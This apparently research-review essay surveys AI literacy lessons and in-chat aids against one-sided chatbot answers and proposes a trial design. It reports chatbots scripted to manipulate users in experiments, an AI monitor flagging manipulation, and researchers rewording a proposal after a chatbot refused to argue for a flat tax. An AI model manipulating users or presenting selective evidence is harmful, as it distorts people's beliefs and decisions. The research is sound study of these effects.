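People who read a notice learn that a chatbot may argue for one side, but they don't practice finding what it left out. An AI literacy lesson takes longer, from fifteen minutes to several weeks in the cases below, but it can explain why chatbots give slanted answers and let people practice a response. Researchers have tested both, though hardly ever with accurate but one-sided answers.

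### Playing the part of a model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play a language model in training. They first pick the most likely next word in a sentence, as a model does when learning from large amounts of text, and their error score falls when they pick well. Then they copy example answers. One example suggests that New York was once the American capital, so the "correct" reply to a question about the capital is New York, which shows how a model can learn mistakes from its examples. Finally, they choose between pairs of replies by following a ranking that represents people's preferences. Some of the tasks show how a model learns to write persuasively and to tailor its appeals to one person.

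The experiment included 274 American adults. About half took the LLMimic tutorial, and the rest watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then rated their own AI literacy on ten statements. The LLMimic group scored 55.2 out of 70, and the video group scored 51.4. About two-thirds of the difference came from three statements, which covered how people train AI, its main concepts and the tools used to program it. The groups did not differ significantly on the two statements about noticing and preventing AI's influence on their decisions.

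Each person then dealt with one of three chatbots, with an imaginary $100 to spend or a hotel to book. This is the share who did what the chatbot wanted:

| What the chatbot wanted | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to the charity Save the Children | 76% | 69% |
| Money for itself, by any manipulation it could think of | 32% | 26% |
| A booking at a hotel it was promoting | 60% | 45% |
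| All three together | 59% | 48% |

Across all three scenarios, the tutorial cut the odds of going along with the chatbot by 42 per cent, with a plausible range from 4 to 65 per cent. The effect was not statistically significant in any single scenario. The drop was about as large for the charity's chatbot as for the manipulative one, which looks more like general resistance to chatbots than better judgement.

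Fan and colleagues acknowledge this but also see signs of discernment. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 on average against $63) and less to the manipulator ($43 against $61). However, only 11 people in each group paid the manipulator. The researchers also report that the LLMimic group found the hotel chatbot more truthful, and they class its recommendations as ethical. But the "truthfulness" item asked whether people felt they had enough information to decide. The chatbot was instructed to recommend only promoted hotels and to encourage people to go over their budget, so feeling well informed by it was not necessarily a sign of good judgment.

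The hotel scenario is still the closest of the three to a one-sided answer. The chatbot promoted one hotel while cards beside the chat showed the prices and ratings of four others. People who had taken the tutorial spent 9.5 minutes on the task, versus 7.0 for the video group, and may have used the extra time to compare the cards. Most chatbot users don't have such cards.

People with higher literacy scores were no less likely to be persuaded, so the scores do not explain why the tutorial worked. Knowledge of AI is also harder to raise than before-and-after scores suggest. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave 605 Americans an interactive tutorial, the same material as plain text, or nothing. One tutorial let people redefine the categories in a dataset and watch the results change, which teaches that results depend on how someone chose to define the categories.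 Scores on that topic rose from 53 to 67 per cent, but they also rose from 46 to 58 per cent among people who had no lesson. Across all four topics, once earlier scores were taken into account, the interactive tutorials had no significant advantage over the text or over nothing.

### Practising a response

A workshop in a French middle school had clearer effects on what people did. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compares 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who attended it with 40 who did not. In two hours, the pupils learned how language models produce text and discussed common faults in their answers. Then they worked in small groups, each with a goal and a first prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, and either rewrote it or asked the chatbot for more.

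Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts omitted something the problem depended on. The researchers did not tell the pupils about the omissions.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
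| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop rejected more of the bad prompts and only slightly more of the good ones. This is the desired pattern, but their discernment score on the prompts (d′) was not significantly higher. Workshop pupils scored about five points higher out of 20 with follow-up questions, while the others showed no detectable gain, perhaps because they asked less useful questions.

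The groups in this comparison may have differed from the start, because timetables decided which classes attended, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. The incomplete prompts were easier to catch than a one-sided answer, because pupils could compare them with the exercise sheet on the desk. Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out two skills that matter more here, recognising sycophancy and checking facts against outside sources. They also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce people's over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

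In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught 87 people who work in higher education to recognise the limits of AI, write prompts and evaluate answers. The trainees then built 214 chatbots, and the researchers analysed 17,407 messages that the trainees, their colleagues and eventual users exchanged with the chatbots over a year and a half.

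Trainees mostly applied the techniques that the course had built into its template for a chatbot's instructions. The template had a slot for the chatbot's role, and 88 per cent of the trainees' instructions gave one. The course also taught trainees to include worked examples and to make the chatbot reason in steps, but the template had no slots for these. Only 31 per cent of the instructions included worked examples, and only 2 per cent asked for reasoning in steps.

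The trainees also tested their chatbots the way a cooperative student would. They had tried 91 per cent of the routine uses that turned up later, but only 6 of the 23 adversarial ones, such as getting the chatbot to ghostwrite an assignment. Of the cases where a chatbot gave away answers to users, 92 per cent involved a chatbot whose instructions forbade it. The trainees knew about the problem, but most had never tried to break their own rule. They were not tested before the course, so the results can't show what it changed. The results still suggest that a lesson on slanted answers should have people look for a slant, since knowing that slants exist may not lead them to check for one.

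### Learning from being misled

Komissarov's *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching AI literacy as a form of inoculation. In this proposal, learners first trust AI too much, then suffer a failure that has consequences for them, and finally learn which answers to accept, which to check and which to take to an expert. The failure serves as the weakened dose, and Komissarov argues that explanation cannot replace it, because telling students that AI makes mistakes is like McGuire's supportive defence, which protected people least.

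These lessons are only loosely comparable to inoculation. Telling students about AI's mistakes is closer to a forewarning than to a supportive defence, and an example of a failure doesn't include a rebuttal, as McGuire's refutations did. Komissarov also concedes that classic inoculation protects a view people already hold, while these lessons have to build a new skill.

The evidence so far is one course with 57 students and no comparison group, plus two anecdotes from it. In the first, a student let the AI design a whole program, which then failed in front of the class. The second is closer to the problem of one-sided answers. A student asked the AI about the statistical method for a project, and the AI praised the method at length without mentioning a fundamental error in the design. After a classmate spotted the error at once, the student always asked the AI what was wrong with an approach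 before asking whether it was good.

The student found out only because someone else pointed out what was missing, so a lesson based on this idea would have to show what each answer left out.

### Aids during the conversation

An aid that appears while people use the chatbot doesn't depend on their remembering a lesson. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested such aids with 477 people who thought they were trying out a health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, for example that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some people saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to press it before continuing, while others could ignore it. The rest had no aid.

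McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University article, that nearly half of those who could choose to check did so. Only people who pressed a button trusted the chatbot less. The icon alone did not help, and notices about AI's general limits also have a poor record. However, people who chose to press the button may have been more doubtful to begin with.

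The resident asking about free buses would find every claim confirmed, so the button would help her only if it brought up evidence that the answer omitted.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested an aid that interrupts users while they chat. A cartoon dog sits beside the chat while a separate AI model reads every exchange. When the model flags one of five kinds of manipulation, the dog barks and shows the suspected kind with a short question for the user to consider. The researchers had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of ten manipulative turns. One group had no help, two had a briefing beforehand and two had the dog. One of the briefed groups also had to write an example of manipulation, and one of the dog groups had to write a reply to each warning before continuing.

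People without help followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 71.7 per cent of the time. The rate was 53.7 per cent for people shown warnings they could dismiss, the only statistically significant improvement. It was 63.0 per cent for people who had to reply to the warnings, and about 60 per cent after either briefing. With 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the other three versions.

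One of the scripted turns resembled selective presentation. The chatbot described one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in one plain sentence, although the first hotel was more expensive and had worse reviews. Half of the people without help chose the first hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those with dismissable warnings. Participants had links to both hotels' listings, so they could act on a warning immediately.

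The warnings did not make people better at pointing out manipulation. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the group that resisted best reported no more awareness of manipulation than the others, so it is hard to say what the dog taught them. People may also have become more reluctant to take good advice, which the study could not detect because it counted only the choices that followed manipulative turns.

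The dog barked without a scripted reason about four times in 28 turns and missed about one manipulative turn in ten. Poonsiriwong and colleagues raise two other problems. The monitor has to read whole conversations, which are often private, so they want it to run on the user's own device. It is also a second source of influence, which someone with other motives could use to steer people. A more basic problem is that the monitor may need to know the subject to notice that an answer omits a fact. The model recognised the slanted hotel description partly by its lopsided length, but an omission may leave no such sign.

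*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a larger effect from pointing out a chatbot's manipulation as it happens. People moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the view the chatbot was pushing without these disclosures, and 3.3 points with them. This study, too, tested resistance to a manipulator.

Aids may also leave people worse off once they stop using them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real, and could discuss the items with an AI system. Their accuracy was 21 per cent higher on average during the assisted sessions. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3 per cent. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to test people with the aid switched off.

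### Asking the chatbot for the rest

The most obvious aid is to ask the same chatbot for the strongest evidence against its answer, which needs no new software. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this. The closest study is *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that was balanced, always disagreed with them or always agreed. Of those whose chatbot disagreed, 59 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 31 per cent for the balanced chatbot and 33 per cent for the agreeable one. So people do respond to the other side when a chatbot presents it. However, a chatbot that always disagrees is also one-sided, and the study did not measure whether the new opinions were better founded.

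In the herbal tea example, if the woman asks for the strongest evidence against the tea and gets six unfavourable studies, they cancel out the six favourable ones and her belief drops from 98 per cent to 50. That is a large improvement, but the full record would put her at 20 per cent. She would do better to ask how many studies exist and how their results divide, since an accurate answer to that question would bring her to 20.

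Asking for the other side has limits. A second question may well correct a slant that came from her own wording, but if a seller has told the chatbot to promote the tea, she needs to ask somewhere else. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model pushed to supply many facts makes more mistakes, so she should also ask for sources and open a few. And since a chatbot can find something to say against almost anything, she has to judge whether the new facts change the conclusion.

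### What a lesson should contain

These findings suggest that a lesson should teach one specific action. Pupils from the French workshop asked follow-up questions twice as often, while LLMimic, which mainly explained how models work, reduced donations to a charity as well as payments to a manipulator. Koriat and colleagues found that people judged their own answers more accurately after writing down a reason against them. For selective evidence, the action could be to ask, "How much evidence is there on this, and what does the rest of it show?" In the free-bus case, asking this could bring up the former cyclists and the unchanged number of cars.

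The practice material should consist of accurate answers, some of them one-sided. Players of Bad News barely improved at judging headlines that used techniques the game hadn't covered, so practice on false or emotional messages will probably not carry over to calm, true ones. After each attempt, the teacher should show the learner what the answer left out, because the exercise doesn't otherwise reveal it.

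The exercise should also include fair answers, because when people in 12 European countries watched videos about manipulation, they began to see manipulation in harmless posts too. A learner who asks the question about a fair answer should find that the remaining evidence agrees with it, and should then get credit for accepting it. The French pupils may have kept their trust in good prompts because the workshop had them predict whether each prompt would work, rather than teaching them to distrust prompts.

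People will also need reminders. The French test came two days after the workshop, and the LLMimic test came within the same session, so neither shows how long a lesson's effect lasts. In the research on prebunking videos, a reminder worked when it repeated the explanation but not when it repeated the warning. A reminder here should therefore restate the question, and the chat window would be a good place for it. The results from AI Watchdog favour a prompt that people can dismiss, since requiring a reply gave no clear benefit. However, people could type anything in that reply, so asking them for one specific thing might still help.

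No one has tested this combination. Each part rests on evidence from a neighbouring problem, and the parts might not work together.

### Whether users should have to do this

A reasonable critic will say that lessons and aids put the work on users when it should fall to chatbot companies. Someone who wants to know whether a tea helps with sleep shouldn't need a course in questioning chatbots first, and a company can improve the answers for everybody by changing its chatbot's instructions once. In the JANUS tests, an extra instruction removed most of the slant in two models' wording, whereas about half of Liao and Sundar's participants ignored an optional check that took one click. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who trusted AI more followed the manipulative suggestions more often and reported less awareness of manipulation. The link was modest, and the researchers measured trust afterwards,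 but it suggests that the people who most need a lesson may be the least likely to look for one.

Companies' incentives are also poor. Komissarov cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, in which users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or decisions. A company that trains its models to earn good ratings could end up with more one-sided answers, and may need outside pressure to avoid this.

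The critic is right about ordinary assistants, where the company controls the default answer and can make it balanced. But a campaign that wants to persuade people has no reason to fix its chatbot, and disclosure rules won't reach every campaign. Even with a well-designed assistant, some users will want to hear that they are right, as Komissarov points out, and a user who asks only why free buses are a good idea may get only arguments in favor. Lessons are worth developing for those cases, but companies shouldn't treat them as a substitute for balanced answers.

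## How to test an intervention against selective evidence

Most trials of warnings and lessons measure whether people change their minds less after talking to a chatbot. With selective evidence, people should resist an answer only when it leaves out something important, so a trial also needs to measure whether they make that distinction. One experiment could do this with about as many people as Orchinik and Rand had in their two experiments on warnings.

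Suppose researchers want to test a short lesson that teaches people to ask how much evidence there is on a question and what the evidence they haven't been shown suggests. They randomly assign people to take either this lesson or one of the same length on another subject, such as the history of AI. People then rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot about it and rate it again. In each group, a random half talk to a chatbot that gives only one side, and the other half talk to a balanced one.

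### What each group is for

| | One-sided answer | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson on evidence | How far selected facts move people without help | How far a fair account moves them |
| Lesson on evidence | Whether the lesson reduces that movement | Whether the lesson also makes people resist fair answers |

Researchers need to give balanced answers to some trained and some untrained people. Otherwise, they would count everything people learned from a one-sided answer as harm, and they could not tell whether training improved people's judgement or just made them discount every answer.

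Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, make the same case about false news. They recommend having people rate a mix of true and false items, with discernment (how well people tell the two apart) as the main result, and then checking each kind of item separately to see which ratings changed. For selective evidence, balanced and one-sided answers replace the true and false items, much as Appel and colleagues varied truth and manipulation independently in their vaccine headlines.

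All the chatbot's claims have to be true, or the lesson may work only by helping people catch errors. The researchers could write a bank of facts on each topic, have fact-checkers confirm them and tell the chatbot to use nothing else. Models sometimes add other claims even then, as one did in the JANUS tests, so someone also has to check the conversations afterwards. The researchers should report the errors in each group rather than discard the conversations that contain them. People who took the lesson may ask more questions and so draw out more errors, and discarding their conversations would undo the random assignment. One-sided and balanced answers should also have the same tone and number of facts, so that people can't recognise the slant by the style.

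The chatbot may refuse to argue the side it is assigned. Before the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the chatbot refused in five of ten test runs to argue for a flat tax that would cost some poorer people more, and offered to compare tax systems instead. After the researchers reworded the proposal slightly, the chatbot argued for it in all ten runs. They also did not tell the chatbot which notice each person had seen, so it could not adapt to the notice. Researchers testing a lesson should likewise not tell the chatbot who has taken it.

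### Slanted answers that point the right way

On half of the topics, the one-sided answer should favour the conclusion that the full evidence supports. On those topics, the missing facts would change how sure a fair reader should be, but not which side to take. If one-sided answers always favoured the wrong conclusion, people who rejected whatever the chatbot argued for would look like good judges.

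*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice, shows how much the proportion of correct advice affects the results. In the study, 75 per cent of the advice was right. With one interface, people followed 67.8 per cent of the correct advice and rejected 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice. With the other, they followed 77.4 per cent of the correct advice but rejected only 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice. People trusted the advice more with the second interface but were no better at telling good advice from bad. They still made the right choice more often, 67 per cent of the time against 62, because most of the advice was right. If only half of it had been right and people had behaved the same way, they would have made the right choice 56 per cent of the time with either interface.

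Researchers who study how humans might supervise AI already use advisers that are right half of the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, sometimes after talking to a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen answer. Their accuracy barely changed, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. People who had been right ended with the right answer only 49.3 per cent of the time when the adviser contradicted them, while people who had been wrong did so 74.7 per cent of the time. People can therefore tell a good case from a bad one to some extent without any lesson, and a lesson has to improve on that.

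### The difference measure

After a one-sided answer, a person's shift is how far they moved towards the chatbot's side. After a balanced answer, it is how far they moved towards the conclusion that the full evidence supports. The main result of the trial is how much the lesson reduced the shift after one-sided answers, minus how much it reduced the shift after balanced ones:

(untrained shift − trained shift, one-sided) − (untrained shift − trained shift, balanced)

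Suppose untrained people shift 8 points after either kind of answer. If a notice above the chat window halves both shifts, the measure is 4 − 4 = 0, because people have only become harder to persuade. If a lesson halves the shift after one-sided answers and doesn't change the other, the measure is 4 − 0 = 4.

This works only if untrained people shift about equally after both kinds of answer. The resident in the free-bus example would shift 12 points after the one-sided answer and 4 after the balanced one. A warning that halved both shifts would score 6 − 2 = 4, the same as a good lesson. Shifts can easily be this unequal. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, nearly twice as many people changed their opinion after a chatbot that opposed them as after a balanced one.

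The problem is well known in statistics. The tutorial *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns that when a difference of this kind is small compared with the other effects in the experiment, it may come from the scale. As a rule of thumb, the difference is large enough to interpret when the two kinds of answer have the same effect in one of the groups. Researchers could run a pilot to find topics on which a balanced answer moves untrained people about as far as a one-sided one. These would most likely be topics where the evidence clearly favours one side. Researchers could also report the reductions as percentages, which Guay and colleagues accept as an alternative. For the resident, both reductions are 50 per cent, which shows that the warning led the resident to discount both kinds of answer equally.

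Simple subtraction also gives a point lost after a balanced answer the same weight as a point saved after a one-sided one. If most answers people get are balanced, the losses should count for more. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to fix such weights before collecting data, so that they can't later pick the ones that make their intervention look best.

### How many people it takes

The number of people depends on how widely their shifts vary. With a standard deviation of 20 points, and the usual standards of an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, each of the four groups needs

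n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

people. Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. The 4 at the front is there because the measure combines four averages, each with its own random error. To detect a difference of 4 points, n is 4 × 7.85 × 400 ÷ 16, or about 785 people per group and some 3,100 in all.

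Comparing trained and untrained people after one-sided answers alone involves only two averages, so the 4 in the calculation becomes a 2. That takes about 393 people in each of two groups, or 785 in all. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, testing whether an effect disappears under some condition takes at least four times as many people as finding the effect. The need for more people is probably one reason researchers so rarely include balanced answers.

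The assumed standard deviation is realistic. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* planned for a standard deviation of 24.5 points and expected people's starting opinions to explain 45 per cent of the variance, which leaves a standard deviation of about 18 points once those opinions are accounted for.

But 3,100 people are enough only if the lesson doesn't also reduce the shift after balanced answers. Suppose it reduces the shift by 5 points after one-sided answers and by 3 after balanced ones. The average reduction is still 4 points, which 785 people across the four groups would be enough to detect. The difference is now only 2 points, though, and detecting that takes more than 12,500 people. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistician's blog post, works through this pattern. A trial with 785 people would have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting the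 difference, and when it did, its estimate would on average be more than three times the true difference. A small trial that reports a significant gain in judgement therefore needs repeating with more people.

The most efficient way to gain precision is to have each person talk to both kinds of chatbot, about different topics and in random order. Sommet, Weissman and colleagues (2022), in *How many participants do I need to test an interaction?*, found in simulations that mixing comparisons within and between people raised the chance of detecting an effect by 75 per cent. This design would cut the trial to about 1,570 people, or fewer if those who shift a lot in one conversation also tend to shift a lot in the other. The risk is that the first conversation affects the second, because someone who has just read a balanced answer may notice that the next one is lopsided. Researchers could check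 for this by analysing the first conversations separately.

Even the full trial could not precisely compare how well the lesson works on slanted answers that favor the right conclusion and on those that favor the wrong one. Detecting a 4-point difference between the two would again take about 12,500 people. The researchers should report both results with their margins of error and avoid drawing strong conclusions from a gap between them.

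### Distance from the full record

People can also do well on the difference measure without reaching a sound belief. Someone who dismisses a one-sided answer changes their belief less, and so does someone who asks for the missing studies and weighs them. A fifth group could read the complete evidence on each topic without a chatbot, and their average belief would show what people conclude from all of it.

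In this invented example, everyone starts at 50 and people who read the full record end at 58. Each figure in the first three columns is a group's average belief after the conversation:

| | Balanced answer | One-sided, right way | One-sided, wrong way | Difference measure | Average distance from 58 after one-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 58 | 62 | 46 | – | 8 |
| Notice that halves every shift | 54 | 56 | 48 | 0 | 6 |
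| Lesson that makes people resist one-sided answers | 58 | 56 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
| Lesson that gets people halfway to the full record | 58 | 60 | 52 | 4 | 4 |

Both lessons score 4 on the difference measure, but people end up closer to the full record after learning to look for the missing evidence. The notice also brings people closer after one-sided answers, but leaves them 4 points short after balanced ones.

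Researchers should calculate the distances using each group's average on each topic. Individual beliefs vary a lot even among people who have read everything, so measuring each person's distance would make the gain hard to detect. If 800 people read the full record on 20 topics, with 40 people per topic, the average for each topic has a margin of error of about six points. Using fewer topics would make the averages more precise, but the results would provide less evidence about topics outside the trial.

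### Who decides what the full record is

Experts who disagree about whether buses should be free may still be able to agree on which facts someone should know before deciding, so a panel of them is probably the best available judge on a policy question like this. A panel drawn from one side could slant the benchmark. Even a fair panel can't settle how much to care about poor passengers or traffic, so the opinions of ordinary people who have read the panel's list of facts make a better benchmark than the panel's own opinions.

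Health questions often have systematic reviews, in which researchers use a published method to find and assess every relevant study. A review gives a much firmer answer to how many studies exist and what they found. It can still miss unpublished studies, and it goes out of date, so a chatbot might accurately cite a trial published after the review. The experimenters would therefore have to limit the chatbot to studies in the review.

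Researchers who construct their test cases know the complete evidence because they wrote or chose it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories. A judge who had not read the story had to choose between two answers to a question about it. An expert who had read it argued for a randomly chosen answer and could reveal short passages that the software marked as genuine. In each round the judge could see at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story. Almost no one could guess the answer beforehand. Judges were right 74 per cent of the time with one expert and 84 per cent with two experts who argued for opposite answers. With one human expert, 52 per cent of judges' errors occurred because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence.

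The genuine passages are much like a one-sided accurate answer, although the experts could also write whatever they liked around them. A trial on selective evidence could use an invented tea with twenty invented studies. The researchers could then calculate the right belief and also measure what people believe after reading all twenty. But nobody knows or cares about an invented tea, and people seem easier to persuade on unfamiliar subjects. A sensible design would use invented cases for the main test and add some real topics that have systematic reviews, to see whether the result holds for them.

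### Overconfidence

A one-sided answer can leave people too sure of themselves even when they lean the right way. In a constructed case, researchers can ask how many of the twenty studies favoured the tea and have people give a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the number. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about nine in ten of the ranges will contain it. Ranges as narrow as those Brenner and colleagues' students gave after hearing one side would contain it much less often. A good lesson should widen the ranges more after one-sided answers than after balanced ones.

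A trial should also let people answer "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice gave up that option for answers that were more often wrong, and they felt more confident. People relied on the AI less when they were paid for accuracy. Payment could therefore hide a weakness that people show in ordinary use, so a trial should either not pay for accuracy or compare people who are paid for it with people who aren't.

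Michael and colleagues combined belief and confidence in one score, the base-2 logarithm of the probability a judge assigned to the right answer. A judge who says 50 per cent loses one point, and one who is 98 per cent sure of the wrong answer loses 5.6, so judges do best by reporting exactly how sure they are. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between people's confidence and the truth, so lower is better. After talking to a single adviser, people scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent.

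### Whether people asked for the other side

If the lesson teaches a question, the researchers should check whether people ask it. Coders who don't know who took the lesson can count the conversations in which someone asks what other evidence exists. These counts are better evidence than a survey. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency*, people who had seen the chatbot's instructions reported arguing back more, but they reported it after giving their final opinion, so it is not clear that arguing back protected them.

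The researchers also have to decide how the one-sided chatbot responds when a user asks for the evidence it left out. It could give the missing evidence, as an ordinary assistant probably would, or change the subject, as a campaign's chatbot might. It can't reply that there is no other evidence, because that would be false. Testing both responses would show whether the lesson works only with a cooperative chatbot. For the chatbot that changes the subject, the researchers could provide a searchable archive of the evidence and record who opens it.

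Participants should also be free to leave the conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* required at least two rounds, so it could not show whether the notice would have led people to avoid the chatbot. Someone who avoids every chatbot after a lesson will resist one-sided answers but lose the benefit of fair ones.

### Protecting useful persuasion

An intervention that weakens persuasion in general also weakens helpful persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz alone or with a persuader. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised their scores more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answers, and lowered them more when it argued for the wrong ones. A lesson that halved the model's influence would also halve the gains. Fan and colleagues ask for research on helping people distinguish malicious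 from helpful persuasion, which their tutorial did not clearly do.

If a trial finds no significant loss after balanced answers, that does not show the lesson was harmless. Researchers can decide beforehand the largest loss they would ignore and test whether the true loss is smaller. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* used this kind of test for its AI label, with a limit of 3.7 points in either direction. With 785 people per group, a lesson that had no effect on balanced answers would have about an 80 per cent chance of passing the test with a three-point limit. Three points is most of the four-point gain expected from the lesson, so even a trial of this size would offer only rough reassurance.

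### A week and a month later

Follow-ups can measure whether a change of opinion lasts or whether the lesson still works. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the lesson's four-point gain shrank as much, to about 1.6 points, a study would need nearly 20,000 people to detect it.

A more useful test is to have people talk to a chatbot about a new topic a week or a month later, to see whether the lesson still works. If the intervention is an aid in the chat window, researchers should also test people with it switched off, because people in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* got worse at judging news on their own after a month of help. Each follow-up needs different people, because a test straight after a lesson is itself practice, as Maertens and colleagues found with their video. About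 3,100 people also have to finish each follow-up. If four in five come back, as in Linegar and colleagues' election study, researchers have to start with about 3,900, and if only half do, with about 6,300.

Dropout can distort the result if the lesson drives away the people who would have learned least. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9 per cent of people who saw no warning dropped out after random assignment, compared with 10.3 per cent of those who saw a general warning and 11.6 per cent of those who were also told the chatbot's side. These differences could be due to chance, but a lesson takes more effort than a notice and so may drive more people away. Giving the comparison group a lesson of equal length should help. Researchers should also report who left and work out how the result would change if those people had learned nothing.

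### Other chatbots and other kinds of evidence

People may learn to recognise the habits of the chatbot they practised with, so the test should use a different model, preferably two. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different later training. One shifted opinion by 8.62 points and the other by 11.76, so a lesson that works against one chatbot may be too weak against another.

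Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that researchers who use chatbots to correct false beliefs rely too heavily on randomised trials that measure short-term changes in attitude. They read the published conversations from an experiment in which a chatbot argued people out of conspiracy theories. A single paragraph of instructions produced 1.4 million words, and the chatbot often used counselling techniques that the paragraph did not mention, such as reflecting people's views back to them. Some people resisted because they found the chatbot naive, and one complained that it saw "everything as sunshine and rainbows".

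If researchers choose at random who gets a one-sided chatbot, the average difference between groups is an effect of that choice, even if no two conversations are alike. Wardle and colleagues are right to conclude that a trial can't control its central variable, the conversation, but this is a bigger problem when researchers try to explain why a lesson worked. Opinion ratings can't show whether people questioned the evidence or just disliked the chatbot.

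Several of their recommendations would improve the trial with little extra work. Researchers can publish the chatbot's full instructions, try more than one version of them, and ask people beforehand what they think the chatbot knows and whose interests it serves. They can also closely read a sample of the 3,100 conversations, chosen by a rule they fix in advance.

Wardle and colleagues also doubt that an ordinary debriefing is enough after a conversation that adapted to each person's replies. Researchers should show participants the missing evidence before they leave and check that their beliefs have moved towards those of people who read the full record. Otherwise, some would go home with a lopsided view of a real health question. This debriefing teaches untrained participants part of what the training covers, which is another reason to use new people for each follow-up.
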